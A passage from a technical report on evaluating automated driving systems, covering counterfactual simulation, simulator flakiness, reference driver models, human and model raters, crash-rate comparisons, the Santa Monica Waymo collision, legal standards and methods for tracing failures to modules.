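The predicted total is within 1% of the true total because two errors cancel out. Roy-Singh and colleagues expected this, since a typical driver would have avoided some of the real collisions and failed to avoid some of the near-collisions. But the cancellation depends on the mix of scenes. The test set had about four near-collisions for each collision, while the relevant part of the database had about fifteen. If the same averages held at that ratio, the method would predict roughly 1.8 collisions for each one that occurred. This is a rough extrapolation,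 because the team chose the 82 scenes to represent the range of human responses. In a second set of 168 dashboard-camera scenes, most of them collisions, the method predicted 79 collisions when 131 had occurred.

The team then used the method on Nuro's own software. In 250,000 re-simulated miles, the ADS started six conflicts, with an expected total of 0.4 injury-causing collisions and 1.7 that damaged only property. They also put the ADS into 205 reconstructed human conflicts, where it collided in 26. The original drivers had collided in 103, but many of the scenes were included because someone had crashed, which biases the comparison in the ADS's favour. The modelled human's expected total of 68 collisions is a fairer comparison, although Nuro built the ADS, the simulator and the human model.

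### Recorded people and recorded images

A replayed road user follows the recording whatever the simulated car does. In the SHRP2 scenes, assuming that nobody reacts doubled the predicted number of collisions. In the dashboard-camera scenes, the same assumption raised the prediction only 8% above the true count, because most of those drivers had crashed anyway.

The effect grows as the simulated car moves away from its recorded position, a shift that Roy-Singh and colleagues call pose divergence. In one of their re-runs, a car in the next lane cut in almost exactly where the simulated ADS was. The other driver had made the lane change relative to the test car's recorded position, so the simulation made the driver look far more aggressive. The scene can still test how an ADS handles a dangerous cut-in, but it is weak evidence that this collision would have happened.

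Reaction models introduce their own errors. Nuro's model probably overestimated the risk of injury in six conflicts between the ADS and a cyclist, because it let cyclists brake but not steer off their recorded path. Inspection of these conflicts suggested that a slight swerve might have been enough to avoid a collision.

Recorded images have a similar problem, because they show the scene from where the car actually went. If the recorded car braked at 4 metres per second squared and the simulated one keeps its speed, they are 2 metres apart after one second and 8 metres apart after two. By then, a parked van may hide someone whom the recorded camera could see. Giving the planner a list of objects avoids the need for images but bypasses the detector, so a team that has retrained its detector on images of people in dark coats learns nothing about the new detector from such a run. The team can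 still run the new detector on the recorded images up to the point where the car's path would change.

### Identical runs with different results

A simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this in five combinations of simulator and driving system. They call a test soft flaky if a measured quantity, such as the smallest distance to another car, varies between runs, and hard flaky if the verdict changes between pass and fail. In one example from CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, two runs began from the same scene, but the car hit a bicycle in one and missed it in the other.

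Between 4% and 68% of tests showed notable variation in the measured quantities, depending on the combination. Hard flakiness ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on both the combination and the requirement tested, and was lowest in a set-up that checked only lane keeping. An earlier study, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and discarded them. An investigator should not discard flaky tests, because an event in which the car only just hits or misses someone is especially likely to be flaky.

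The problem persists in newer work. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios in CARLA were flaky, and that "no collisions with other vehicles" was among the requirements most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, so the simulators may not explain the whole difference.

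Some randomness is deliberate, as when a simulated laser scanner occasionally loses points. Engineers can repeat it exactly by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. Other variation comes from the game engines that some simulators run on. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as sources. Concurrency means that several calculations run at once, and they may finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference in the car's position changes the next image, which changes the next steering command, so the difference between runs can grow.

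Suppose developers are testing a repair to software that collides in 40% of re-runs of an event. One collision-free run of the new version is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old version would also pass 60% of the time. Six in a row are better evidence, since the old version would do that only about 5% of the time, but they don't show that the new version is safe. Even after ten runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision probability in this one simulated event is 26%.

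Two methods are meant to reduce the number of repetitions. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96% in three set-ups. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in two simulators and treats a verdict as more reliable when the simulators agree. Neither method can show that the verdict is right. Two simulators that agree may, for example, share the same unrealistic braking model.

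### Learned simulators

Neural rendering addresses the problem of invalid images. A network trained on the recorded images of one scene can render that scene from positions the camera never occupied. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) used this to let driving software execute its own plans in scenes from nuScenes.

The researchers chose 14 recorded sequences, removed the moving road users and put one back on a course that would cause a collision in about 4 seconds. The inserted vehicle stood still in the test car's lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small changes in the inserted vehicle's position, angle and speed. They tested UniAD and VAD, two networks from 2023 that turn camera images directly into a planned path. An optional correction step moves the planned path away from places where the network predicts other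 objects will be. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that triggered braking whenever the network's own detections included an object less than 2 seconds ahead.

| System | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
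| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |

In the stationary tests, the braking rule avoided at least 90% of collisions using the networks' own detections, so poor images can't explain why the uncorrected planners hit the vehicle about nine times out of ten. The planners are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

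Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested how well the networks detected objects in the rendered images. On the original routes, replacing real images with rendered ones barely changed UniAD's detection score (0.490 to 0.489) and lowered VAD's from 0.449 to 0.413. In the edited scenes, the networks detected the inserted vehicle 83% to 100% of the time at distances of 5 to 15 metres. However, the renderer produced visible errors when the car strayed far from its recorded path or came very close to an object, as often happens just before a collision. It also couldn't render rainy scenes or pedestrians accurately enough to include them, and without pedestrians it couldn't have been used to re-run the Tempe crash.

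World models are networks that take past video and an intended path and generate video of what might follow. Some developers present them as a way to find out what would have happened in a recorded event if the vehicle had taken a different path. This claim cannot be tested on real driving, because each event happens only once and there is no recording of the alternative.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, used the CARLA simulator to run the same scripted world several times. In a typical case, the first run recorded a car emerging from a side street while the test car followed its original path. In the second run, the test car accelerated, braked or stopped, and the other car still emerged. In the third, the test car moved as it had in the second, but the other car stayed where it was. They then gave a world model the first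 1.5 seconds and the changed path, and compared the next second of video it generated with the second and third runs. A score of 1 means that the video matches the second run, where the other car emerged, and 0 means that it matches the third, where the other car did not.

Over 186 cases, a model called Vista scored 0.38 and another called DrivingWorld scored 0.31. Their videos looked more like a world in which the event never happened. The cause lies mainly in what the models received:

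direct prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

counterfactual prediction: p(Yₐ′ | H, F)

Here Y is the video, H the shared history, a′ the changed path and F the rest of the original recording. H doesn't show that a car is about to emerge from the side street, but F does. A model that never receives F can therefore generate a plausible future in which the street stays empty.

When Zhang and colleagues projected the later recorded images into the new viewpoint and used the models to fill the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. But images from a different case with a similar event still scored 0.62 and 0.64, so a high score doesn't prove that the right car appeared in the right place. A separate measure of visual difference detected the substitution.

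The method also assumes that other road users would have behaved as recorded. Zhang and colleagues limit it to about a second, because people take roughly that long to react. Even a second may be too long if the cyclist reacts quickly to the horn. Analysts need the recording after the takeover to know who else was there, but the same recording contains people's responses to the takeover. Analysts have to separate the two by judgement or with a model of human reactions.

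### Validating a simulator for one event

Engineers can validate the parts of a simulator separately by comparing simulated with measured braking, running a detector on real and rendered images, and comparing modelled reaction times with those of real drivers. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that its simulation assumptions match the vehicle's actual performance. Engineers can then re-run whole events with known outcomes, which often exposes poor reconstructions. Of 239 dashboard-camera scenes that Roy-Singh and colleagues examined, 17% were reconstructed badly, and about a tenth of the rest failed basic checks for other reasons.

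A simulator that passes such tests on average can still be wrong about a particular event. The Nuro method came within 1% of the total in the SHRP2 scenes, but its most likely outcome matched the recorded severity in only 91% of them, compared with 79% for always predicting "no collision". In the dashboard-camera scenes, the method's match rate fell to 51%.

Whether a simulated outcome can be trusted depends as much on the margin of the event as on the quality of the simulator. Suppose validation shows that a simulator's errors in the final gap between two road users are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the simulated car misses a cyclist by 0.27 metres, there is still about an 18% chance that the real car would have hit her. If it misses her by 3 metres, that chance is negligible. People are most likely to argue about events with small margins,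 where average accuracy is least reassuring. The average may also come mostly from cars following cars, in which case it is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy for cyclists at dusk.

### What a re-run report must disclose

An outsider can't check a bare statement that "simulation showed no contact". For that, a report needs to include:

- the moment of departure from the record, and the reason for choosing it
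- the exact versions of the driving software and the simulator, with their settings and random seeds
- which road users repeated their recorded movements and which reacted, with the reaction times and braking limits assumed for them
- the source of the sensor input, and how far the simulated car had moved from its recorded position at the decisive moment
- the result of an unchanged re-run, compared with the recording
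- the number of runs and the spread of their results, including any runs that analysts discarded
- the smallest gap or the impact speed, and the method used to convert speed into injury risk
- validation results for similar events, such as cyclists at night
- how many other events the company simulated, and how it chose which to report

Waymo's 2020 paper meets several of these requirements. It explains the choice of software version, describes how other road users behaved and reports every contact found. But the reaction models were proprietary and produced only one result per event, so a reader can't tell which of the 29 simulated contacts would disappear with a driver who reacted slightly faster, or how many of the takeovers without contact would have become collisions with one who reacted slightly slower. To find out, an outsider would need either the recorded paths and the models' parameters,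 or a company willing to run the outsider's assumptions through its own simulator and publish the results.

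## Judging whether a behaviour was acceptable

A re-run can show that the simulated car would have hit the cyclist at 2.5 metres per second, but not whether that was bad driving, because a good human driver might have hit her too, or might never have come up behind her so fast. People judge this using written rules, a model of a human driver, reviewers' opinions, or the rate at which human drivers have similar events, and the same event can pass one of these standards and fail another.

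### Explicit rules

Traffic law supplies many rules, but a program can't check a phrase like "a safe distance". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces some of these phrases with formulas. For one car following another, it sets the smallest gap that prevents a collision in a stated worst case. In that case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The gap is

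d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind and B the braking of the car ahead. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the car ahead.

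Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8. The gap is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

An investigator can calculate the required gap for every moment of a recording. If the ADS chose to follow at 25 metres when the required gap was longer, it broke the rule. If another driver cut in 25 metres ahead, that driver caused the shortfall, and the investigator judges the ADS on whether, within half a second, it braked firmly enough to restore the gap.

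Anyone with the recording can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over an expert's opinion. But the verdict depends heavily on the chosen values.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 metres |
| The car behind brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 24 metres |
| The car ahead brakes at 4 instead of 8 | 18 metres |
| The response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 metres |

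A driver following one second behind at this speed leaves a gap of 20 metres. That is less than half the gap required under the original values, but it is acceptable if the car ahead can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The formula does not determine which braking value to use.

RSS is mostly a standard for judging how a car drives before an emergency. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call this conflict avoidance in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They distinguish it from collision avoidance, the hard braking or swerving once a conflict has begun.

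Rules can also conflict. Suppose a van has double-parked on a street with a solid centre line, and its driver is unloading beside it. A car passing the van may have to cross the line to leave the driver enough room. A rulebook handles such conflicts by ranking the rules and measuring how badly each option breaks them.

| Option | Shortfall in distance from people | Time across the solid line | Delay |
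|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | None | None | 10 minutes |
| Pass over the line | None | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.6 metres | None | 5 seconds |

If distance from people ranks highest, followed by the solid line and then delay, the car compares the options on distance first and rejects squeezing past. It then compares the other two on the solid line and waits. If delay ranked above the line, the car would cross the line to pass. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, in which case either choice is acceptable under it.

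Under a strict ranking, coming one centimetre too close to a person outweighs any delay, however long. Designers can add tolerances, but each one is another judgement that somebody has to defend. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, add that hand-written rules take painstaking work to develop and can work poorly in situations that their writers overlooked.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

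A reference driver model lets analysts judge behaviour without a rule for every situation. They put a computational model of a human driver into a counterfactual simulation of the event and check whether that driver would have avoided the collision. The quality of the driver model limits how reliable the result can be.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. An annex describes two "competent and careful" drivers as sets of equations, which regulators can use to decide whether a collision was preventable:

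- The competent and careful driver model (CCDM) uses fixed limits. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model waits 1.15 seconds to represent human perception and reaction. It then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
- The Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the threat. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared as a precaution and up to 6 when a collision is imminent.

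Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models, neither of which can steer, on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, the US recordings that Nuro also used. In each one, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the human's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

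| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Start of braking compared with the human | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The CCDM's fixed delay explains much of its lateness. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle is 0.85 metres from the line. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the CCDM can brake when it is 0.1 metres over the line. At 1 metre per second, the car is almost 0.7 metres over before the CCDM brakes. In all three collisions, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. A person would recognise the urgency and probably react sooner.

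The FSM has the opposite problem of braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. This can make the standard unfair. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane and then suddenly cuts in. The FSM has already slowed for the drift, which a careful person would have ignored, so it avoids a collision that the person could not. Regulators would then call the collision preventable and blame the ADS for failing to do something no human would have done. If they used the CCDM instead, they might excuse a collision that ordinary drivers avoid.

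The human drivers in the sample weren't selected for skill, and two-thirds were under 35. Olleja and colleagues excluded events in which distraction had contributed, which favours the humans. They also excluded crashes, but only 3 of the 685 candidate events were crashes, so this explains little of the gap. Because the sample is small, with 3 collisions in 24 events that needed a response, the CCDM's true collision rate in such events could be from about 3% to 32%. The result also covers only cut-ins to which people responded by braking.

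### NIEON and the Chandler crashes

Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is non-impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. This driver's response time depends on how the situation develops, and the driver can steer as well as brake. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real person is that consistently attentive, so NIEON is a harder standard than the average driver.

They applied it to reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Waymo's service area in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 simulated conflicts, another road user did something unexpected and the Waymo car had to respond.

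| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON also reduced the severity of five other collisions and failed to reduce it in one. Waymo's system prevented only two more collisions than NIEON, which is too few to establish that it is better. The difference in injury risk is more informative because it also includes the effect of making collisions less severe. Waymo's system left 7% of the original risk, while NIEON left 16%.

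Waymo built both the driving system and the reference model, and its own researchers ran the study. Scanlon and colleagues published it through SAE, an engineering society, in April 2026, four years after Waymo first released it. Publication lets outsiders criticise the method, but it is not an independent repetition of the study.

Scanlon and colleagues also gave NIEON the Waymo car's speed and position at the start of each conflict, to isolate collision avoidance. If the Waymo car had approached a junction too fast, NIEON would have too, so the comparison would not have revealed the mistake.

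Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD updates its estimates of other people's intentions as the scene unfolds, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says it can also show how a competent driver would anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict altogether. The company has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test that claim.

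### Human raters

People can recognise bad driving, such as a car edging through a group of schoolchildren, even when no rule describes it. The usual procedure is to have several raters grade the same recording and then compare their grades. The recording should stop before the outcome, because people who know that someone was hurt tend to judge the preceding decisions more harshly.

The raters' agreement needs careful measurement, because most driving is fine. Suppose two raters review 100 events, each calls 90 acceptable, and they give the same answer on 86. That sounds good, but two people who handed out grades at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

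κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each rater rejects 10 events, but they have only 3 rejections in common. A developer's list of faults would therefore be very different depending on which rater they relied on.

Reviewing a large fleet this way takes too many people, so researchers have tried to train or prompt programs to give the same verdicts. Patrikar and colleagues paired driving scenes with possible actions, such as "accelerate" or "nudge left", and had people label each of the 1,275 pairs "unsafe", "safe" or "reasonable". "Safe" meant legal and physically safe but not what a reasonable driver would choose, such as stopping on an empty road. They then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret images, to assign the same labels.

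| Information given to the model | Reasonable actions it recognised | Unsafe actions it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The scene and the action only | 24% | 72% |
| Also similar cases from ordinary driving | 27% | 68% |
| Also similar cases from ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Without crash reports, the model was too cautious and called 37% of the reasonable actions unsafe. With crash reports, it agreed with people about reasonable actions far more often but missed half of the unsafe ones. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that, because their collection of reports was small, the model sometimes took the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety. When they also made the model consider alternative actions, the share of unsafe actions it called reasonable fell from 36% to 24%.

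A fault reviewer that misses half the unsafe actions is of little use, although newer models may do better. The experiment also treats the human labels as correct, so it measures whether a program agrees with those people, not whether they were right or whether another group would agree with them. The actions were also coarse, so "accelerate" could be reasonable or reckless depending on the speed.

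### Comparison with human event rates

Another approach is to compare how often a kind of event occurs per mile with the rate for human drivers. This is positive risk balance applied to a fleet's record. It doesn't require judging any particular manoeuvre. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did.

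The comparison must define an event the same way on both sides, which is difficult. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers, it had to discard about 25% of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). It then kept only those that a typical human driver would have reported to the police. The institute found the results encouraging, but it could study only Waymo because no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

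Human crash rates are also uncertain. Waymo (2023) found that they varied considerably between data sources, even for the same place. Measuring the risk of rare outcomes also requires a very large number of miles. Americans have a fatal crash roughly once in 80 to 100 million miles, so average drivers would have only two or three in 220 million. Over that distance, a fleet that halved the risk of a fatal crash could therefore have a similar record to one that didn't reduce it at all.

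Even a perfect comparison of rates cannot show whether a single act was acceptable. In San Francisco in late 2025, a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes video in which the cat stays under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouches beside the car and tries to lure it out. The car then pulls away. Critics argued that a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. The event does not appear in injury statistics, but the same behaviour could have hurt the woman if she had been reaching under the car.

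### Grading caution as well as collisions

A standard that counts only collisions rewards timid driving, because a car can avoid hitting anyone by not moving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose an outside test that also measures caution. They define behavioural safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle responding to or interacting with traffic unsafely, even when all the vehicle's parts work. The definition covers hazards the vehicle creates for others, for example by braking so hard that the car behind hits it.

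In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the test to Autoware, an open-source driving system. They chose 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic, and created 33 to 99 cases for each. They based the difficulty of a case on the braking it required. A cut-in, for example, was high-risk if it needed harder braking than 99% of human drivers had used in recorded cut-ins. They ran each case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if there was a collision in any run.

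Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Liu and colleagues also rated its behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. At a crosswalk, for example, they classed keeping 3 to 8 metres from a pedestrian as normal and more than 8 metres as conservative.

| Skill | Cases with a collision | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | None | Overcautious in 81% |
| Following another car | None | Overcautious in every case at steady speed |
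| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | None | Waited several seconds too long in 71% |
| Car encroaching from the next lane | None | Aggressive in 51% before the encroachment |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 79% | Failed |
| Car joining a roundabout | 46% | Failed |

Autoware was overcautious with pedestrians at crosswalks and hit most of those who crossed elsewhere, so an average caution score would have been misleading. Caution also didn't affect whether a skill passed. Autoware passed car following despite keeping an excessive distance in every steady-speed case. Developers can use the grades to see what to improve, but a company that cared only about passing could ignore them.

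The roundabout result shows that a car can follow the rules and still drive badly. Autoware had the right of way and did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver had entered its path. Under a plain priority rule, the other driver is to blame. Liu and colleagues find Autoware's choice understandable but count it as a weakness, because a careful driver would have seen that the other car wasn't going to stop.

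They also estimated an overall crash rate. Ordinary simulated traffic produces too few crashes to measure, so they made dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common and corrected for it afterwards:

crash rate = average of [crash × p(x) / q(x)]

Here "crash" is 1 if a test drive ended in a collision and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of that drive's traffic in normal conditions, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If the test makes a certain cut-in 100 times more common, each crash caused by that cut-in counts as one hundredth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, the estimate was one crash in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of one in about 330,000 miles.

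Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users instead of making it find them with its sensors, so the test didn't cover its detectors. A real detector would probably have made the result worse. Autoware is also a research platform, so its score is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis such as Waymo's.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

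Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 miles per hour. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The company did not name the model in that statement or publish the assumptions behind the figure.

The comparison plausibly accounts for the reaction. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the whole difference comes from the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later. A computer could easily react that much faster than a person.

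NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into the broader question of whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The investigation also covers the speed limits and the car's behaviour after the impact.

If Waymo's model works like NIEON, it takes over only when the child appears, so the modelled human starts at the Waymo car's speed of 17 miles per hour. The comparison then shows what an attentive person would have done from that speed, but not whether an attentive person would have chosen it.

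A lower initial speed would have prevented the collision. Constant braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 miles per hour, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so the same reaction and braking would have stopped it before it reached the girl. The modelled human slowed from 17 to 14, a reduction of 93, so a person with those slower reactions would have stopped in time from 9 miles per hour (9² = 81). These figures assume that the girl appeared at the same distance in front of the car and followed the same path.

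Waymo can answer that 17 mph was already well below the limit. A car that slowed to 9 mph beside every row of stopped vehicles would hold up traffic and might tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. It is also easy to name a better speed once you know a child was about to run out.

Much of the evidence of danger was there before the crash. A careful driver knows that children get out of cars during drop-off and that a tall SUV can hide a child completely. The crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, where the same hazard was still present.

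Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the lower limit moments earlier. The published speeds don't establish this, because the car had turned left after stopping at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph and began to brake 5 metres before the impact, it had about 7 metres in which to reach 17 mph. That requires a gentle acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared. The car's log could show whether it exceeded the lower limit.

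To judge the earlier choice, investigators could measure how fast careful people drive on that block during drop-off. They could also run a model that anticipates hazards, such as ReD, from the corner instead of from the moment the girl appeared. In either case, they should set the standard before looking at the result.

As of 7 September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause and was still investigating all aspects of the crash. The only NHTSA action recorded on the NTSB's page was the opening of its preliminary evaluation.

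### What the law requires

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads in Great Britain safer overall. British courts already compare human motorists with a competent and careful driver. Driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. A court uses judgement to decide this after hearing about the whole drive, whereas a computable model covers only what its designers included.

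UN Regulation 157 and the UN's 2026 rules for fully automated driving make a similar comparison. The differences between the CCDM and the FSM show that much can depend on how regulators turn the words into equations.

The test for a safety defect in US vehicle law is unreasonable risk, not comparison with a human driver, so a manufacturer may have to recall vehicles even if they crash less often than people do. Comparison with human performance can help to show that a risk is reasonable, but it is not a complete defence. For example, a car that avoids most crashes could still have a defect if it regularly drove too fast past schools.

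| | Main comparison | The question in Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | Would such a driver have slowed down before the girl appeared? |
| UN Regulation 157 and the 2026 UN rules | A competent human driver | Could such a driver have prevented the collision? |
| US vehicle law | Unreasonable risk, with no fixed human benchmark | Does the system's usual behaviour near schools create such a risk? |

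The entries for Britain and the UN are hypothetical, since neither set of rules governed the car. When a person drives past a school too fast, a court deals with that person, but the US investigation by NHTSA covers an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. This is because a car running the same software could behave the same way outside any school in the company's service area.

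## Tracing a failure to its cause

A judgement that a car drove badly gives engineers little idea what to repair. In the brake example, the pattern of residuals identified the faulty sensor, but a learned component seldom produces such a pattern. The most direct evidence about causes comes from intervention, in which engineers change one thing, rerun the event and see whether the failure disappears.

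### Replacing one module at a time

Many automated driving systems pass information along a chain of modules. Perception lists the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A simulator stores the true position of every object, so engineers can bypass perception and give the next module a correct list. They can also replace the predictions with the paths the simulated road users actually take.

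Suppose engineers re-run one collision 100 times with each of four versions (the numbers are illustrative).

| Version | Collisions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 80 |
| Perfect perception | 30 |
| Perfect prediction | 35 |
| Both perfect | 5 |

Perfect perception alone prevents 50 collisions, and perfect prediction alone prevents 45. Using both prevents 75 rather than 95, because in some runs either one would have been enough.

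The credit for each module therefore depends on the order of replacement. If engineers replace perception first, perception gets 50 and prediction gets 25. If they replace prediction first, prediction gets 45 and perception gets 30. Averaging over the two orders gives perception (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 and prediction (25 + 45) / 2 = 35, which add up to 75. Each average is the module's Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of a jointly produced gain.

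In the simplest pattern that fits these totals, 30 runs are saved only by perfect perception, 25 only by perfect prediction, 20 by either and 5 by neither. The average credits half of the 20 shared runs to each component. But the totals would be the same if 25 runs could be saved by either replacement and another 5 needed both. If the simulator is repeatable, engineers can distinguish the two patterns by using the same random seeds in every version and comparing the results run by run.

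The credit of 40 is not a forecast of what a repair would achieve, because no real repair makes perception perfect, and even perfect perception would prevent 50 collisions if prediction stayed as it was but 30 if prediction were already perfect. These runs also don't establish that perception matters more than prediction. The difference in credit is 5 collisions, with a standard error of about 6.6 for 100 independent runs per version.

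The division also covers only the modules that somebody replaced. A planner that slowed down earlier might have prevented most of the 80 collisions, but the division misses this because nobody tried a different planner. Some faults lie in how modules combine, such as the interaction between prediction and yielding that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Even when perception has a large share, the division doesn't show whether the cause was a gap in the data, wrong labels or a limit of the network.

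### Automated searches for causes

Trying changes by hand is slow, so *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for two kinds of cause: an object in the scene that triggered an accident, and a setting of the driving software that let it happen. In the paper's example, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped without warning in a simulated roundabout, where another car could have hit it from behind.

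ROCAS first reconstructs the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and the other vehicles. It then looks for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident, leaving the software unchanged. In the roundabout, removing a red truck was enough. ROCAS then compares the messages that the modules exchanged in the runs with and without the accident to find the module where the two runs first diverge.

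Finally, ROCAS restores the original scene and changes only that module's settings. LAV has a network that estimates from camera images the probability that the car should brake, and the software brakes hard if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck partly resembled a red traffic light, and the estimate stayed around 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive through, while raising the maximum speed had no effect. Narrowing the search to one module saves a lot of time, because a large system such as Baidu's Apollo has more than 1,100 settings.

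Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it can find the setting responsible for each. Here, "responsible" means only that a small change to the setting prevents the accident without altering the car's path beforehand. Raising the threshold to 0.5 might also make the car ignore a real red light that scores 0.4. Engineers could equally say that the network's response to red trucks was the functional insufficiency, the truck was the triggering condition, and the low threshold merely passed the error on. Searching only the settings can't show which account is right.

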